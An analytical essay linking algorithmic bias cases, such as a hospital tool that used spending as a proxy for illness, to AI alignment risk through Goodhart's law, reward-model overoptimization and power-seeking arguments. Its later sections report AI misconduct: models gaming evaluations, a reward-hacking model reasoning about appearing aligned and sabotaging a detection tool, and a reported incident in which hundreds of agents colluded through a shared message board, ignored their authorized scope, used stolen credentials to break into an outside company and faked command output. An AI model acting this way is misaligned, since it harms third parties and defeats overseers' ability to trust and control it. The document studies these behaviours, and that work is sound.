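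Still, poor performance does not explain why a particular group suffers from it. A system that failed at random would hurt everybody equally. COMPAS ranked Black and white defendants with about the same accuracy, yet its errors still differed between the two groups. An explanation of a bias case must also include the missing data, the conflicting standards or the bad target. The functionality critique better explains why the system did so much harm and why nobody should have deployed it.

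Raji and colleagues apply the same critique to fears about very capable AI, calling worries about losing control of an intelligent agent "extremely premature." They argue that people who worry about badly specified objectives assume the industry can make AI carry out any clearly stated objective, leaving only the problem of choosing the right one. If the danger is that AI will work too well, they write, "it is a necessary precondition that it works at all." They borrow technology scholar Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on the exaggerations of the people it criticizes.

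This is a strong objection to treating bias cases as small-scale versions of an AI catastrophe, since a tool that cannot tell a qualified applicant from an unqualified one is nothing like a system that could overpower people. But Raji and colleagues were writing in 2022 about systems from the preceding decade, and AI has become much more capable since then. Their judgment that the worry is premature would need new evidence today.

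Their account of the worry also leaves out an important version of it. Brauner and Chan complain that nobody can reliably make AI carry out the objectives its developers choose. A system can be very competent and still be unreliable about what it uses its competence for, just as a brilliant employee can ignore instructions. Such a system has to be capable to be dangerous, but it doesn't have to do what its makers advertised.

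If Raji and colleagues are right about the industry, the frequent failure of its products is a reason to expect that dangerous abilities are further away. But companies and public agencies that deploy products without checking whether they work may also deploy a powerful agent without checking whether it is safe. The bias cases would then support the shared-cause argument's claim about careless organizations, but offer little support for its claim about proxies.

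### Sorting the cases

One way to separate these faults is to imagine the same system, but much better at what it was trained to do. If the harm would disappear, the system lacked ability, and the case gives little reason to fear more capable systems. If the harm would grow, the system may have had the wrong target, and the case could be relevant to more capable systems. Some harms would neither disappear nor grow, because they come from a conflict over what people want or from a salesperson's claims. A system can have more than one fault, so COMPAS appears twice in the table below.

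| Case | Fault | Does greater capability cure or worsen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gender Shades | Poor accuracy for one group, probably from unrepresentative data | Mostly cures it, if developers also collect broader data |
| COMPAS: unequal error rates | Two standards of fairness conflict when base rates differ | Shrinks the gap but cannot close it without perfect prediction |
| COMPAS: arrests used in place of crimes | Possibly a wrong target | Worsens it, because a better predictor of arrests copies any bias in policing more exactly |
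| Amazon's hiring tool | Wrong target, combined with poor performance | Cures the random results but probably worsens the bias |
| Products that do not work, such as MIDAS | Bad engineering, impossible tasks or false claims | Cures some engineering failures, but not impossible tasks or false claims |

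## Is a badly chosen target the same fault in a classifier and in a powerful AI?

Choosing a bad target is the same mistake in a classifier and in a powerful AI, but the damage grows differently. A classifier learns to predict its target and cannot change it. An AI that searches through many possible answers or actions can find some that raise its score but don't help the real goal, or even harm it. The best-documented wrong target in the literature on bias is health spending used as a proxy for illness, which Brauner and Chan cite. This example shows the mistake clearly but involves hardly any search.

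### A hospital tool that predicted costs

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such software scores roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

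In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the largest of these tools, using its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at an academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Unlike most outside researchers, they had the tool's inputs, its scores, the quantity its makers had trained it to predict, and records of how ill each patient turned out to be.

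The tool used a year of a patient's insurance claims, which included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Spending was the tool's label, the machine-learning term for the quantity a model learns to predict. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

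At the cutoff for the top 3%, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same score, so in effect they had to be sicker to get the same help.

Two obvious checks would have missed this. The first compares the accuracy of the tool's predictions for the two groups, which was roughly equal. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The second compares each group's share of the patients selected with its share of the sample. Black patients were much sicker on average, and their share of the program was too small to reflect that. But someone making this check might have concluded that the tool favored them, because they were 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of the group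 that it selected automatically.

The fault lay in using spending as a measure of illness. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of these patients had insurance, but poorer people may still struggle to find transport, child care or time off work. Distrust and doctors' attitudes probably matter too. In one randomized trial, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was also Black.

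The researchers measured the gap by simulating a different selection. They compared white patients above the cutoff with Black patients below it, swapped them whenever the Black patient was sicker, and stopped when the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the automatic group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This result doesn't predict what a better tool would do, because the simulation compared patients by their recorded conditions, which real software would have to predict, and it only replaced white patients with Black ones.

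In a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new models without race as an input, changing only the label each one predicted.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

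All three labels are defensible, and each model was reasonably good at finding patients who ranked high on the other two labels. Yet the model that predicted illness put nearly twice as many Black patients in the top group as the model that predicted cost. The new cost model also selected a smaller share of Black patients than the original tool, although the researchers had fitted it to this hospital's own patients and it presumably predicted their costs better. This second comparison is loose because the new models' results come from only a third of the patients, but the result is what one would expect if the label was the problem.

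Doctors' judgment corrected little of this. Black patients were 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled people at random within each score band, and 29.2% if it had enrolled the patients with the worst predicted health.

Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The two teams kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The new version was a trial, not yet a product, but few bias cases come so close to proving a root cause, because changing only the label removed most of the measured bias.

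### Was cost an innocent choice?

Even an insurer that cared only about its budget might have done better with a label such as avoidable cost instead of total cost. The programs existed partly to save money, but Obermeyer and colleagues point out that they don't reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent medical crises, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up. The manufacturer was also ready to confirm the fault and work on it, which suggests that it had not noticed the problem before.

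Choosing cost as the target was normal in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies used similar software.

In *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022) examined four models that predict whether a patient will return to the hospital within 30 days. They chose the models mainly because they were widely used or well documented, not because of a scandal. All four had a worrying label, because a return to the hospital measures how much care someone uses, which depends on insurance and access as well as need. Wang and colleagues identified possible sources of bias but did not measure harm, and none of the validation studies they found had compared the models' performance for Black and white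 patients. So there is better evidence that developers often choose labels like this than there is about how often these labels harm people.

Testing a label takes little data if a better one is available for comparison. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method called AEquity that reportedly identifies the least biased of several labels using records from 1,024 patients. It can compare them because the data already include chronic conditions and avoidable costs alongside total costs.

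### Why a perfect predictor would not help

Improving the model does not fix a badly chosen target. Suppose a hospital spends $1,000 a year per chronic condition on patients in group A and $800 on patients in group B, and admits anyone whose predicted cost is at least $4,000. Even if the model predicts cost perfectly, patients in group A qualify with four conditions, while patients in group B need five because four conditions cost only $3,200.

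Even if the hospital's software predicted next year's spending to the dollar, the patient in group B with four conditions would still cost $3,200 and would not be selected. A less accurate model might overestimate her spending and select her by mistake, but a perfect model never would. If the target were the number of conditions instead of spending, even a mediocre model would treat the groups about equally.

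Obermeyer and colleagues make the same point about the real tool: "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health." In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe a very similar fear among alignment researchers, that AI will do more harm if developers get better at optimizing objectives without getting better at choosing them. The hospital case is a reason to doubt that more capable systems will correct for badly chosen targets.

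But the harm in the toy hospital has a limit that alignment researchers do not expect in powerful systems. Once the model predicts costs perfectly, it cannot improve any further, so the gap stays at one condition. At worst, the model exactly reproduces the unfairness already in the hospital's spending.

### Predicting a measure and pushing it

The hospital tool was built to predict patients' spending, not to change it. Training a classifier involves a kind of search, since the computer tries many versions of the model and keeps those with smaller errors. But this search changes only the predictions and leaves the patients' bills as they were.

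A hospital might instead use an agent that schedules appointments, approves referrals and sends reminders, and judge it by how little its patients cost. The agent could save money by keeping people healthy or by making appointments hard to get. Kusner and Loftus (2020) remark about the real case, in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, that treatment people can't reach is by definition cheaper. Making appointments hard to get would improve the agent's score while its patients got sicker, and a more resourceful agent would find more ways to do this.

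The classifier and the agent use the same proxy. The classifier reproduces a gap between spending and illness that other people created, while the agent can widen the gap itself.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

This kind of problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. He observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies the term to cases where people use a metric so heavily that optimizing it further is useless or harmful, and distinguishes four ways this can happen.

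**Regressional.** The measure equals the goal plus some error, so anyone who selects for high scores also selects for lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates will usually be less good than their height suggests. If the true value and the error are independent and both follow a bell curve, the expected shortfall has a simple form:

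expected true value above average = (score above average) × V / (V + E)

V is the variance of the true value (how widely it is spread), and E is the variance of the error. If V and E are equal, a candidate who scores 4 points above average is probably about 2 points better than average. The result is disappointing but never harmful, because a higher score still means a better candidate on average.

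In an **extremal** failure, the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not beyond it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a scoring model trained only on cases where longer answers were better. It may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

In the **causal** case, the measure is correlated with the goal, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. For example, informative answers tend to be both long and good, so length is correlated with quality. But padding an answer makes it longer without making it more informative.

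**Adversarial.** Somebody, or some system, manipulates the measure. A student who steals the answer key is a human example.

The hospital tool is closest to the regressional variant, since it selected people using an imperfect measure of the goal. But in the textbook version the errors are random, and here they varied with race. The case was not extremal, because Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score at every level, not just at the top. It was not adversarial, since there is no sign that anybody manipulated the scores. Access to care affects spending separately from illness, so the causal variant could have arisen, but only if someone had tried to improve health by changing spending.

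Strictly speaking, Goodhart's law hardly applies to the hospital tool. The law concerns relationships that break down under pressure, but the relationship between spending and illness was already skewed before anyone built the software, and the software did not skew it further. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) uses Goodhart's law to explain a range of real cases, and overemphasis on metrics is a real pattern. But using the same name for a badly chosen label and a measure that breaks down under pressure hides the difference that matters most here.

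El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimizing a measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the measure's errors, meaning how often very large errors occur. If huge errors are rare but possible, someone who looks at ten options will probably never meet one, but someone who takes the highest-scoring of a billion options may well pick one that scores high only because of a huge error.

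A hospital that selects the top 3% of its patients is searching about as hard as someone who picks the best of 33 options. The hospital's options are all real patients, whose bills have some connection to illness. An AI that writes its own answers, programs or plans chooses from a far larger set, and many of its options may have no connection to the goal.

### How far a score can be trusted

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as the pressure on a reward model increases. A reward model is a program that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Developers use its scores to train chatbots, so it is a proxy for human judgment, and it is itself a classifier. The language model that produces the answers does the searching.

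Human judgments are expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of a human and treated its score as the "true" reward. They used it to compare pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on about 100,000 of these comparisons, and optimized answers against the smaller models' scores to see whether the true score rose too. In one optimization method, best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one that the smaller model scores highest.

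For best-of-n sampling, the results fit this curve:

true reward = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how much the selected answers differ from what the language model would ordinarily write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The number α measures how quickly the true score improves at first, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors take over. A true score of zero is the language model's average before any optimization.

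Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.1. The true reward peaks at d = 5, where it is 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5. At d = 10 it is back to zero, and the benefit is gone. At d = 12 it is −2.4, so the answers are worse than with no optimization. These numbers only illustrate the shape of the curve. In the experiment, choosing the best of 60,000 answers took d to about 3.2, and reaching d = 5 this way would take around 200 billion answers.

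Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results at 60,000 well. Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself by rewarding high-scoring answers, followed a slightly different curve, d × (α − β × log d), that also rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues think the extremal variant caused most of the fall, as the answers moved away from the kind the reward model had learned to judge.

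This did not happen with the hospital tool, because cost was an equally biased guide to illness however hard anyone worked on predicting it. In the reward-model experiment, the proxy was a good guide at first, and optimization made it a bad one.

Some of the results are reassuring. Larger reward models lowered β, and more training data also reduced the damage. More surprisingly, a language model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did not exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion. The gap between proxy score and true score was almost the same for both. A comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that every increase in capability makes a bad target more dangerous.

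Later studies found the same curve in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. The study judged success by how often GPT-4 preferred the new answers, so its measure of true quality was also a model's judgment. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, which also suggests that some proxy failures fade as models become more capable. Researchers are still working out the exact laws. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data.

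The experiment also could not capture any mismatch between what people approve of and what they want, because its "true" reward came from a model. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that, like the OpenAI robot Christian described, learned only to look right to the people judging it. Those people's judgments were a bad label, much like the hospital's costs.

### What happens to the things a target leaves out

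The curve describes particular experiments, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used a mathematical model to work out when optimizing an incomplete target must eventually do harm. In their model, a person cares about several things, but the machine's target includes only some of them. The machine keeps changing the world to score higher on that target for as long as it can.

Their example is a system that recommends posts or videos. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. The value of an outcome is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designer tells the system to maximize only revenue and engagement.

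Suppose none of the four can fall below zero, and the system starts with revenue and engagement at 2 each and variety and well-being at about 6.8 each. The total value is about 17.6. As the system moves attention toward revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four equal 5. A designer who checked the results at that point would see an improvement. But the system can still raise its own score, so it continues until variety and well-being are at zero and the other two are at about 7.1. The total is now about 14.1, lower than at the start.

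Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under their assumptions, a system that settles on a final outcome always pushes whatever the target leaves out to its lowest possible level. They also give conditions under which the person's total loss can be as large as one likes:

- Everything the person values competes for the same limited resources, so the system can always gain a little on its target by taking from something else.
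- No amount of the things in the target can make up for an unlimited loss of something it leaves out.
- The things left out can fall far enough.
- The system pushes its target as high as it will go, and nobody ever changes the target.

The result is impressive because it covers every incomplete target, however sensible. It is a weaker forecast, since real systems stop optimizing at some point and real designers change their minds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can end up better off if she updates the target along the way, or if the target accounts for everything the system might affect. Their theorem is therefore a reason to worry about powerful optimizers with fixed targets, but it doesn't show that imperfect targets always end badly.

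The hospital case meets some of these assumptions. Places in the program were scarce, so giving one to a healthier white patient meant that a sicker Black patient went without, and the label left out what mattered most. But the tool did not push spending up or down. The recommendation system connects the two kinds of problem better because it is an ordinary commercial product, yet it chooses what people see and can change their behavior in ways that raise its score.

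### Cheating in a 2026 model

None of this requires a system to manipulate its measure on purpose. In 2022, Gao and colleagues did not expect their models, from the GPT-3 family, to do so, because the models were not capable enough. They warned that their curve might no longer hold once models became capable of deliberate manipulation.

In June 2026, METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI systems, published estimates of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of work for a skilled person. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted the model's cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours when it counted the cheating as success.

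The range isn't a rate of cheating. It doesn't tell us how many attempts involved a cheat, and a small number on very long tasks might be enough to stretch the estimate a great deal. The lowest figure may also understate what the model can do, since it might have been able to finish some of those tasks honestly. And one model on one set of tests cannot show how common reward hacking is across the industry. But the finding does show that a frontier model could game its tasks badly enough to make a careful evaluator's main measurement almost unusable. (Whether a model that cheats on tests will also deceive or sabotage its developers is a separate question.)

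A classifier that predicts spending can't exploit loopholes in this way. The nearest equivalent is overfitting, in which a model memorizes quirks of its training data and then does badly on new cases. Gao and colleagues count overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law. Developers can catch it by testing the model on data it hasn't seen, but a new test may not catch an agent that exploits loopholes, because the agent could find one in that test too.

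### The part that carries over

The argument for a shared cause is strong here, because the maker of the hospital algorithm and the developer of a powerful AI can both start by choosing the wrong target. Each needs a number to optimize, and the easiest number to collect is rarely what anyone cares about. That number can look excellent on the usual tests, as cost did, and improving the model will not show that the number was the wrong choice.

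The hospital case is good evidence for H, the hypothesis from the earlier worked example that developers often deploy systems aimed at the wrong target without noticing. It is better evidence than Amazon's hiring tool because the researchers could see the label, the fault affected a widely used product, and changing the label removed most of the bias. But like any bias case, it cannot show how much H adds to the risk of catastrophe. The reward-model experiments, the theorem about incomplete targets and METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol are more directly relevant to that question because they concern systems that search. They show that optimization can turn a fairly good proxy into a harmful one, but they fall far short of showing that the harm would be catastrophic.

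A badly chosen target is also easier to fix in the classifier. Obermeyer and colleagues could fix the label because the hospital already had records of illness to check it against. A company that trains an AI to do work too complex for people to judge may have no such records, and if the company finds a better measure, the system will start searching for that measure's weaknesses too.

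## What can a classifier tell us about systems that plan and act?

A classifier can show how developers come to choose a bad target, but not what a system with a bad target does next if it can plan, knows something about its own situation and has reasons to avoid correction. People who give the difference reply think most of the danger comes from what such a system would do. Recent experiments on whether models that learn to cheat also behave worse in other ways help test this view, as does an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents broke into another company's computers while trying to cheat on a test.

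### From a wrong reward to loss of control

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the argument for loss of control into six premises about what will happen by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how power would help those plans.
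2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

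Carlsmith gives each premise a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true, then multiplies all six to get the probability of catastrophe. His estimate was about 5% in 2021 and more than 10% a year later, and he calls it subjective and highly unstable.

This structure limits what a bias case can add. The hospital tool is relevant mainly to the third premise, because the tool had a bad target and still looked good on the usual tests. If someone starts with an overall estimate of 5% and decides, because of such cases, that the third premise is a quarter more likely, her overall estimate rises to a little over 6% if nothing else changes.

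*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), describes how ordinary training could produce the kind of system Carlsmith has in mind. (This is Lawrence Chan, not the Alan Chan who wrote with Brauner.) They assume a developer trains a large network on text and other data, then rewards it for answers and actions that people approve of.

An AI can learn harmful behavior when its reward doesn't match what the developer wants. An AI rewarded for making money on the stock market might learn to manipulate prices, and one rewarded for new scientific findings might learn to falsify data. A scoring model can have the same mismatch, as the hospital tool did.

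Next, the system learns a goal that it carries into new situations. In one experiment that Ngo and colleagues describe, researchers rewarded an agent for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. There were more boxes than keys during training, so collecting keys was always useful. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent kept collecting them competently, although most were now useless. It had learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct.

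A classifier can also learn a wrong rule, as Amazon's hiring tool did when it marked down résumés containing the word "women's." But the rule affects only how the classifier scores the cases people give it, and the classifier cannot obtain more cases on its own.

A more capable system may also know that it is an AI in training, what its supervisors want to see and when they are likely to be watching. Ngo and colleagues call this situational awareness, by which they mean a testable ability rather than consciousness. In a later version of their paper, they report that a 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of difficult questions about topics such as its own architecture and training. A system with this knowledge could cheat only when it did not expect to be caught.

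The hospital tool had no such knowledge, and it would have returned the same scores during an audit. Someone could program a classifier to behave differently during a test, as Volkswagen programmed its diesel engines to do, but then that person would be the one deceiving the testers.

Selection can produce something similar without any understanding. Ngo and colleagues mention an experiment with self-copying computer programs, some of which evolved to stop an unwanted behavior during tests and resume it afterwards. A company that kept retraining a classifier until it passed a known fairness test might end up with one that is fair only on the test's data.

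A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has things like money, computing power and extra copies of itself, and if it isn't switched off. A system that plans could therefore seek these things even though nobody trained it to. This is the most disputed part of the argument, because a reason to seek power isn't always decisive. That depends on the chance of success, the alternatives and the system's other goals. The question doesn't arise for a classifier, because it makes no plans that switching it off would interrupt.

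Finally, a system that plans and acts may hide what it is doing. A classifier can't do this, although its owner can hide its faults. When supervisors punish the misbehavior they notice, they also favor misbehavior they don't notice, so a system can appear to improve during training when it hasn't.

Ngo and colleagues admit that much of this is conjecture about systems nobody has built, but they argue that waiting for firm evidence could mean waiting until the danger has arrived.

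### Damage that does not resist repair

Carlsmith distinguishes technological failures that do passive damage from those that involve active opposition. Plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns can be terrible, but while contamination may be hard to clean up, it doesn't try to spread or to stop the people cleaning it up. A capable system that sought power would actively work against the people trying to correct it. Carlsmith concedes that AI systems without this tendency could do a lot of harm. But the power they already have would limit the harm, and it is hard to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it threatened everyone.

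A biased classifier causes harm passively. The software did not resist when researchers and the manufacturer changed the hospital tool's label. When owners are slow to correct a biased system, the resistance comes from people, who may keep a formula secret or ignore complaints.

Known cases of bias may be a misleading guide to how people would discover faults in more capable systems. People discovered all of these cases in systems that made no attempt to hide them. Even if we had found and fixed every such fault, we would have learned little about a system that behaves well only when people test it.

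This is a strong objection, but it treats the bad measure and the later dangers as separate problems. If a system that learns to exploit a bad measure also tends to become deceptive and resist correction, the measure would be an early cause of those dangers. Bias cases would then be relevant to more of the path to catastrophe than they seem to be.

### Does learning to cheat make a model worse in other ways?

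Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found that training a model to behave badly on one narrow task can make it behave badly on others. They further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. On a selected set of questions about other subjects, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

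Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. So the insecure code alone did not cause the change. Most likely, the model learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give a user insecure code.

The 20% figure needs caution because the rate was lower on a wider set of questions, another AI model graded the answers, and saying that AIs should rule humanity is very different from planning to make it happen. But *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the basic effect by training models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice, even in a model with only half a billion parameters. Researchers at OpenAI linked the effect to patterns inside the model that are associated with villainous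 characters, and found that training on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse it. This suggests that the model had taken on a role rather than acquired a lasting goal, although an agent that plays a villain could still do harm if it has access to real tools.

Betley and colleagues' model learned to imitate the examples, so their study did not test reward hacking. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) comes closer to the question. The researchers gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because they allowed cheating. In one cheat, the model made a program stop early with the signal that means every test has passed.

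When the model learned to cheat, it also got worse on every measure of misalignment the researchers used, although they had not trained it to misbehave in those ways. When they asked it about its goals, roughly half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. After standard safety training on conversations, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved on some tasks where it acted as an agent.

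This is the best experimental evidence that gaming a measure can lead to concealment and sabotage. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers taught the model how to cheat and picked tasks with known loopholes. The cheats were also blatant, and a model might learn something different if it used subtle shortcuts that nobody clearly forbids.

When Anthropic's researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it cheated just as much, but its misalignment on other tasks fell by 75% to 90%. The reward had the same flaw, so a bad measure alone was not enough to produce the wider misalignment. The misalignment seems to have depended more on what the model learned about the meaning of its own cheating, which has no equivalent in a hospital's scoring software.

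### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known security flaw and must use only that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. About 95% of the agents later involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose cheating had disrupted METR's time-horizon estimate. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, but it intended to keep the agents off the open internet and isolated from one another.

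Some of the tasks appear to have been impossible. OpenAI wrote in its August 2026 technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. They discovered that they all shared a service for installing software and could leave each other messages in it. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed there were among the 198 unsolved ones.

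Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Two of them work for METR and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything.

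The agents could have submitted those flags and passed. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they expected an automated scorer to check the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag the wrong way. They spent days trying to fool that check, which OpenAI was not running.

Their search for information about the scoring led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used login credentials they found exposed on the internet, discovered security flaws in the company's systems and ran their own code on its servers. About 700 agents took part. Early on July 12, many of them stopped running, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and the attack then faded. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

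### A bad measure in the hands of an agent

OpenAI traced this behavior partly to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the website offered no way to do so. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time, which training also rewarded. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings in this way more and more often during one of the training runs behind the research model.

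The mistake is much like the one in the hospital tool. The developer wanted the agent to do the task as intended but rewarded the result, which was easier to check. The consequences differed because the agents could keep looking for other ways to get the result. OpenAI also found that agents that spent more effort on reasoning were more likely to join the message board.

The agents were also instructed to use only the specified flaw, a rule that nobody could have given to a classifier, and they ignored it. Many recognized that the attack was out of bounds, and one wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few held back on ethical grounds. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access. But such objections rarely changed what the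 agents did. The hospital tool's designers gave it the wrong target, whereas OpenAI told these agents what it wanted and they still pursued something else that earlier training had rewarded.

| Step toward loss of control | Can a scoring model take it? | What the agents did in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learn from a wrong target or reward | Yes | Earlier training had rewarded similar cheating |
| Carry a goal into new situations | Only as a wrong rule for scoring | Tried to pass by attacking an outside company |
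| Understand that it is being tested | No | Reasoned at length about the scorer, with some false beliefs |
| Seek resources and access | No | Obtained internet access, other people's credentials and administrator rights |
| Avoid correction or shutdown | No | Evaded automated security checks; nobody tested whether they would resist shutdown |
| Conceal its actions | No | Faked the results of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts, all in small experiments |

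The concealment was narrower than the table may suggest. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. Whether developers can rely on a model's reasoning to learn this is a separate question. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting someone, and none that tried.

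### Did the agents have lasting goals?

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. Of 100 agents they looked at that joined during the busiest hour, about 60% were mainly looking for information about the scorer, and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI instead emphasizes solutions, and describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding answers online. The disagreement matters little here, because either way the agents were trying to pass the test.

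The percentages are rough. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol sort most of it, although that model had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

Seeking a high score doesn't fully explain what the agents did. To help others learn about the scorer, some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. Several of these agents had concluded that they would fail anyway, but others still had a lot of time left. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams through an official tool, and it thinks this training led them to use improvised message boards. The self-sacrifice may have the same origin. If so, learned behavior spread to a setting where nobody wanted it, as Ngo and colleagues predict, but that behavior was a habit of helping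 other agents rather than a shared plan to gain power.

The incident does not show that any agent had a goal beyond the test. Some agents handed their notes to successors, and others left scripts that would report on the scorer after the agents had stopped running, but this work still concerned the test. When Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, at least two agents decided to wait for access to return. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports that economist Samuel Hammond distinguishes an AI that misbehaves, as these did, from a true "rogue AI" that has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control.

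This is only weak evidence that such goals were absent. The investigators had agreed not to examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. Astral Codex Ten asks whether an agent would have resisted being turned off if shutdown would have kept it from getting a good score, and nobody has answered that.

Disaster may also be possible without a lasting goal. An agent that cares only about its present task could still do enormous damage if it were capable enough and taking control of whoever assigns its score were the surest way to get a high one. Narrow motives might also become lasting ones. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that one copy of a reward-seeking system might adopt an ambitious long-term goal, by chance or because someone gave it an ambitious task, and pass the goal on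 to other copies through shared memory. The July agents did pass ideas to one another very quickly, but those ideas were about cheating on a test, and the rest of this scenario is conjecture.

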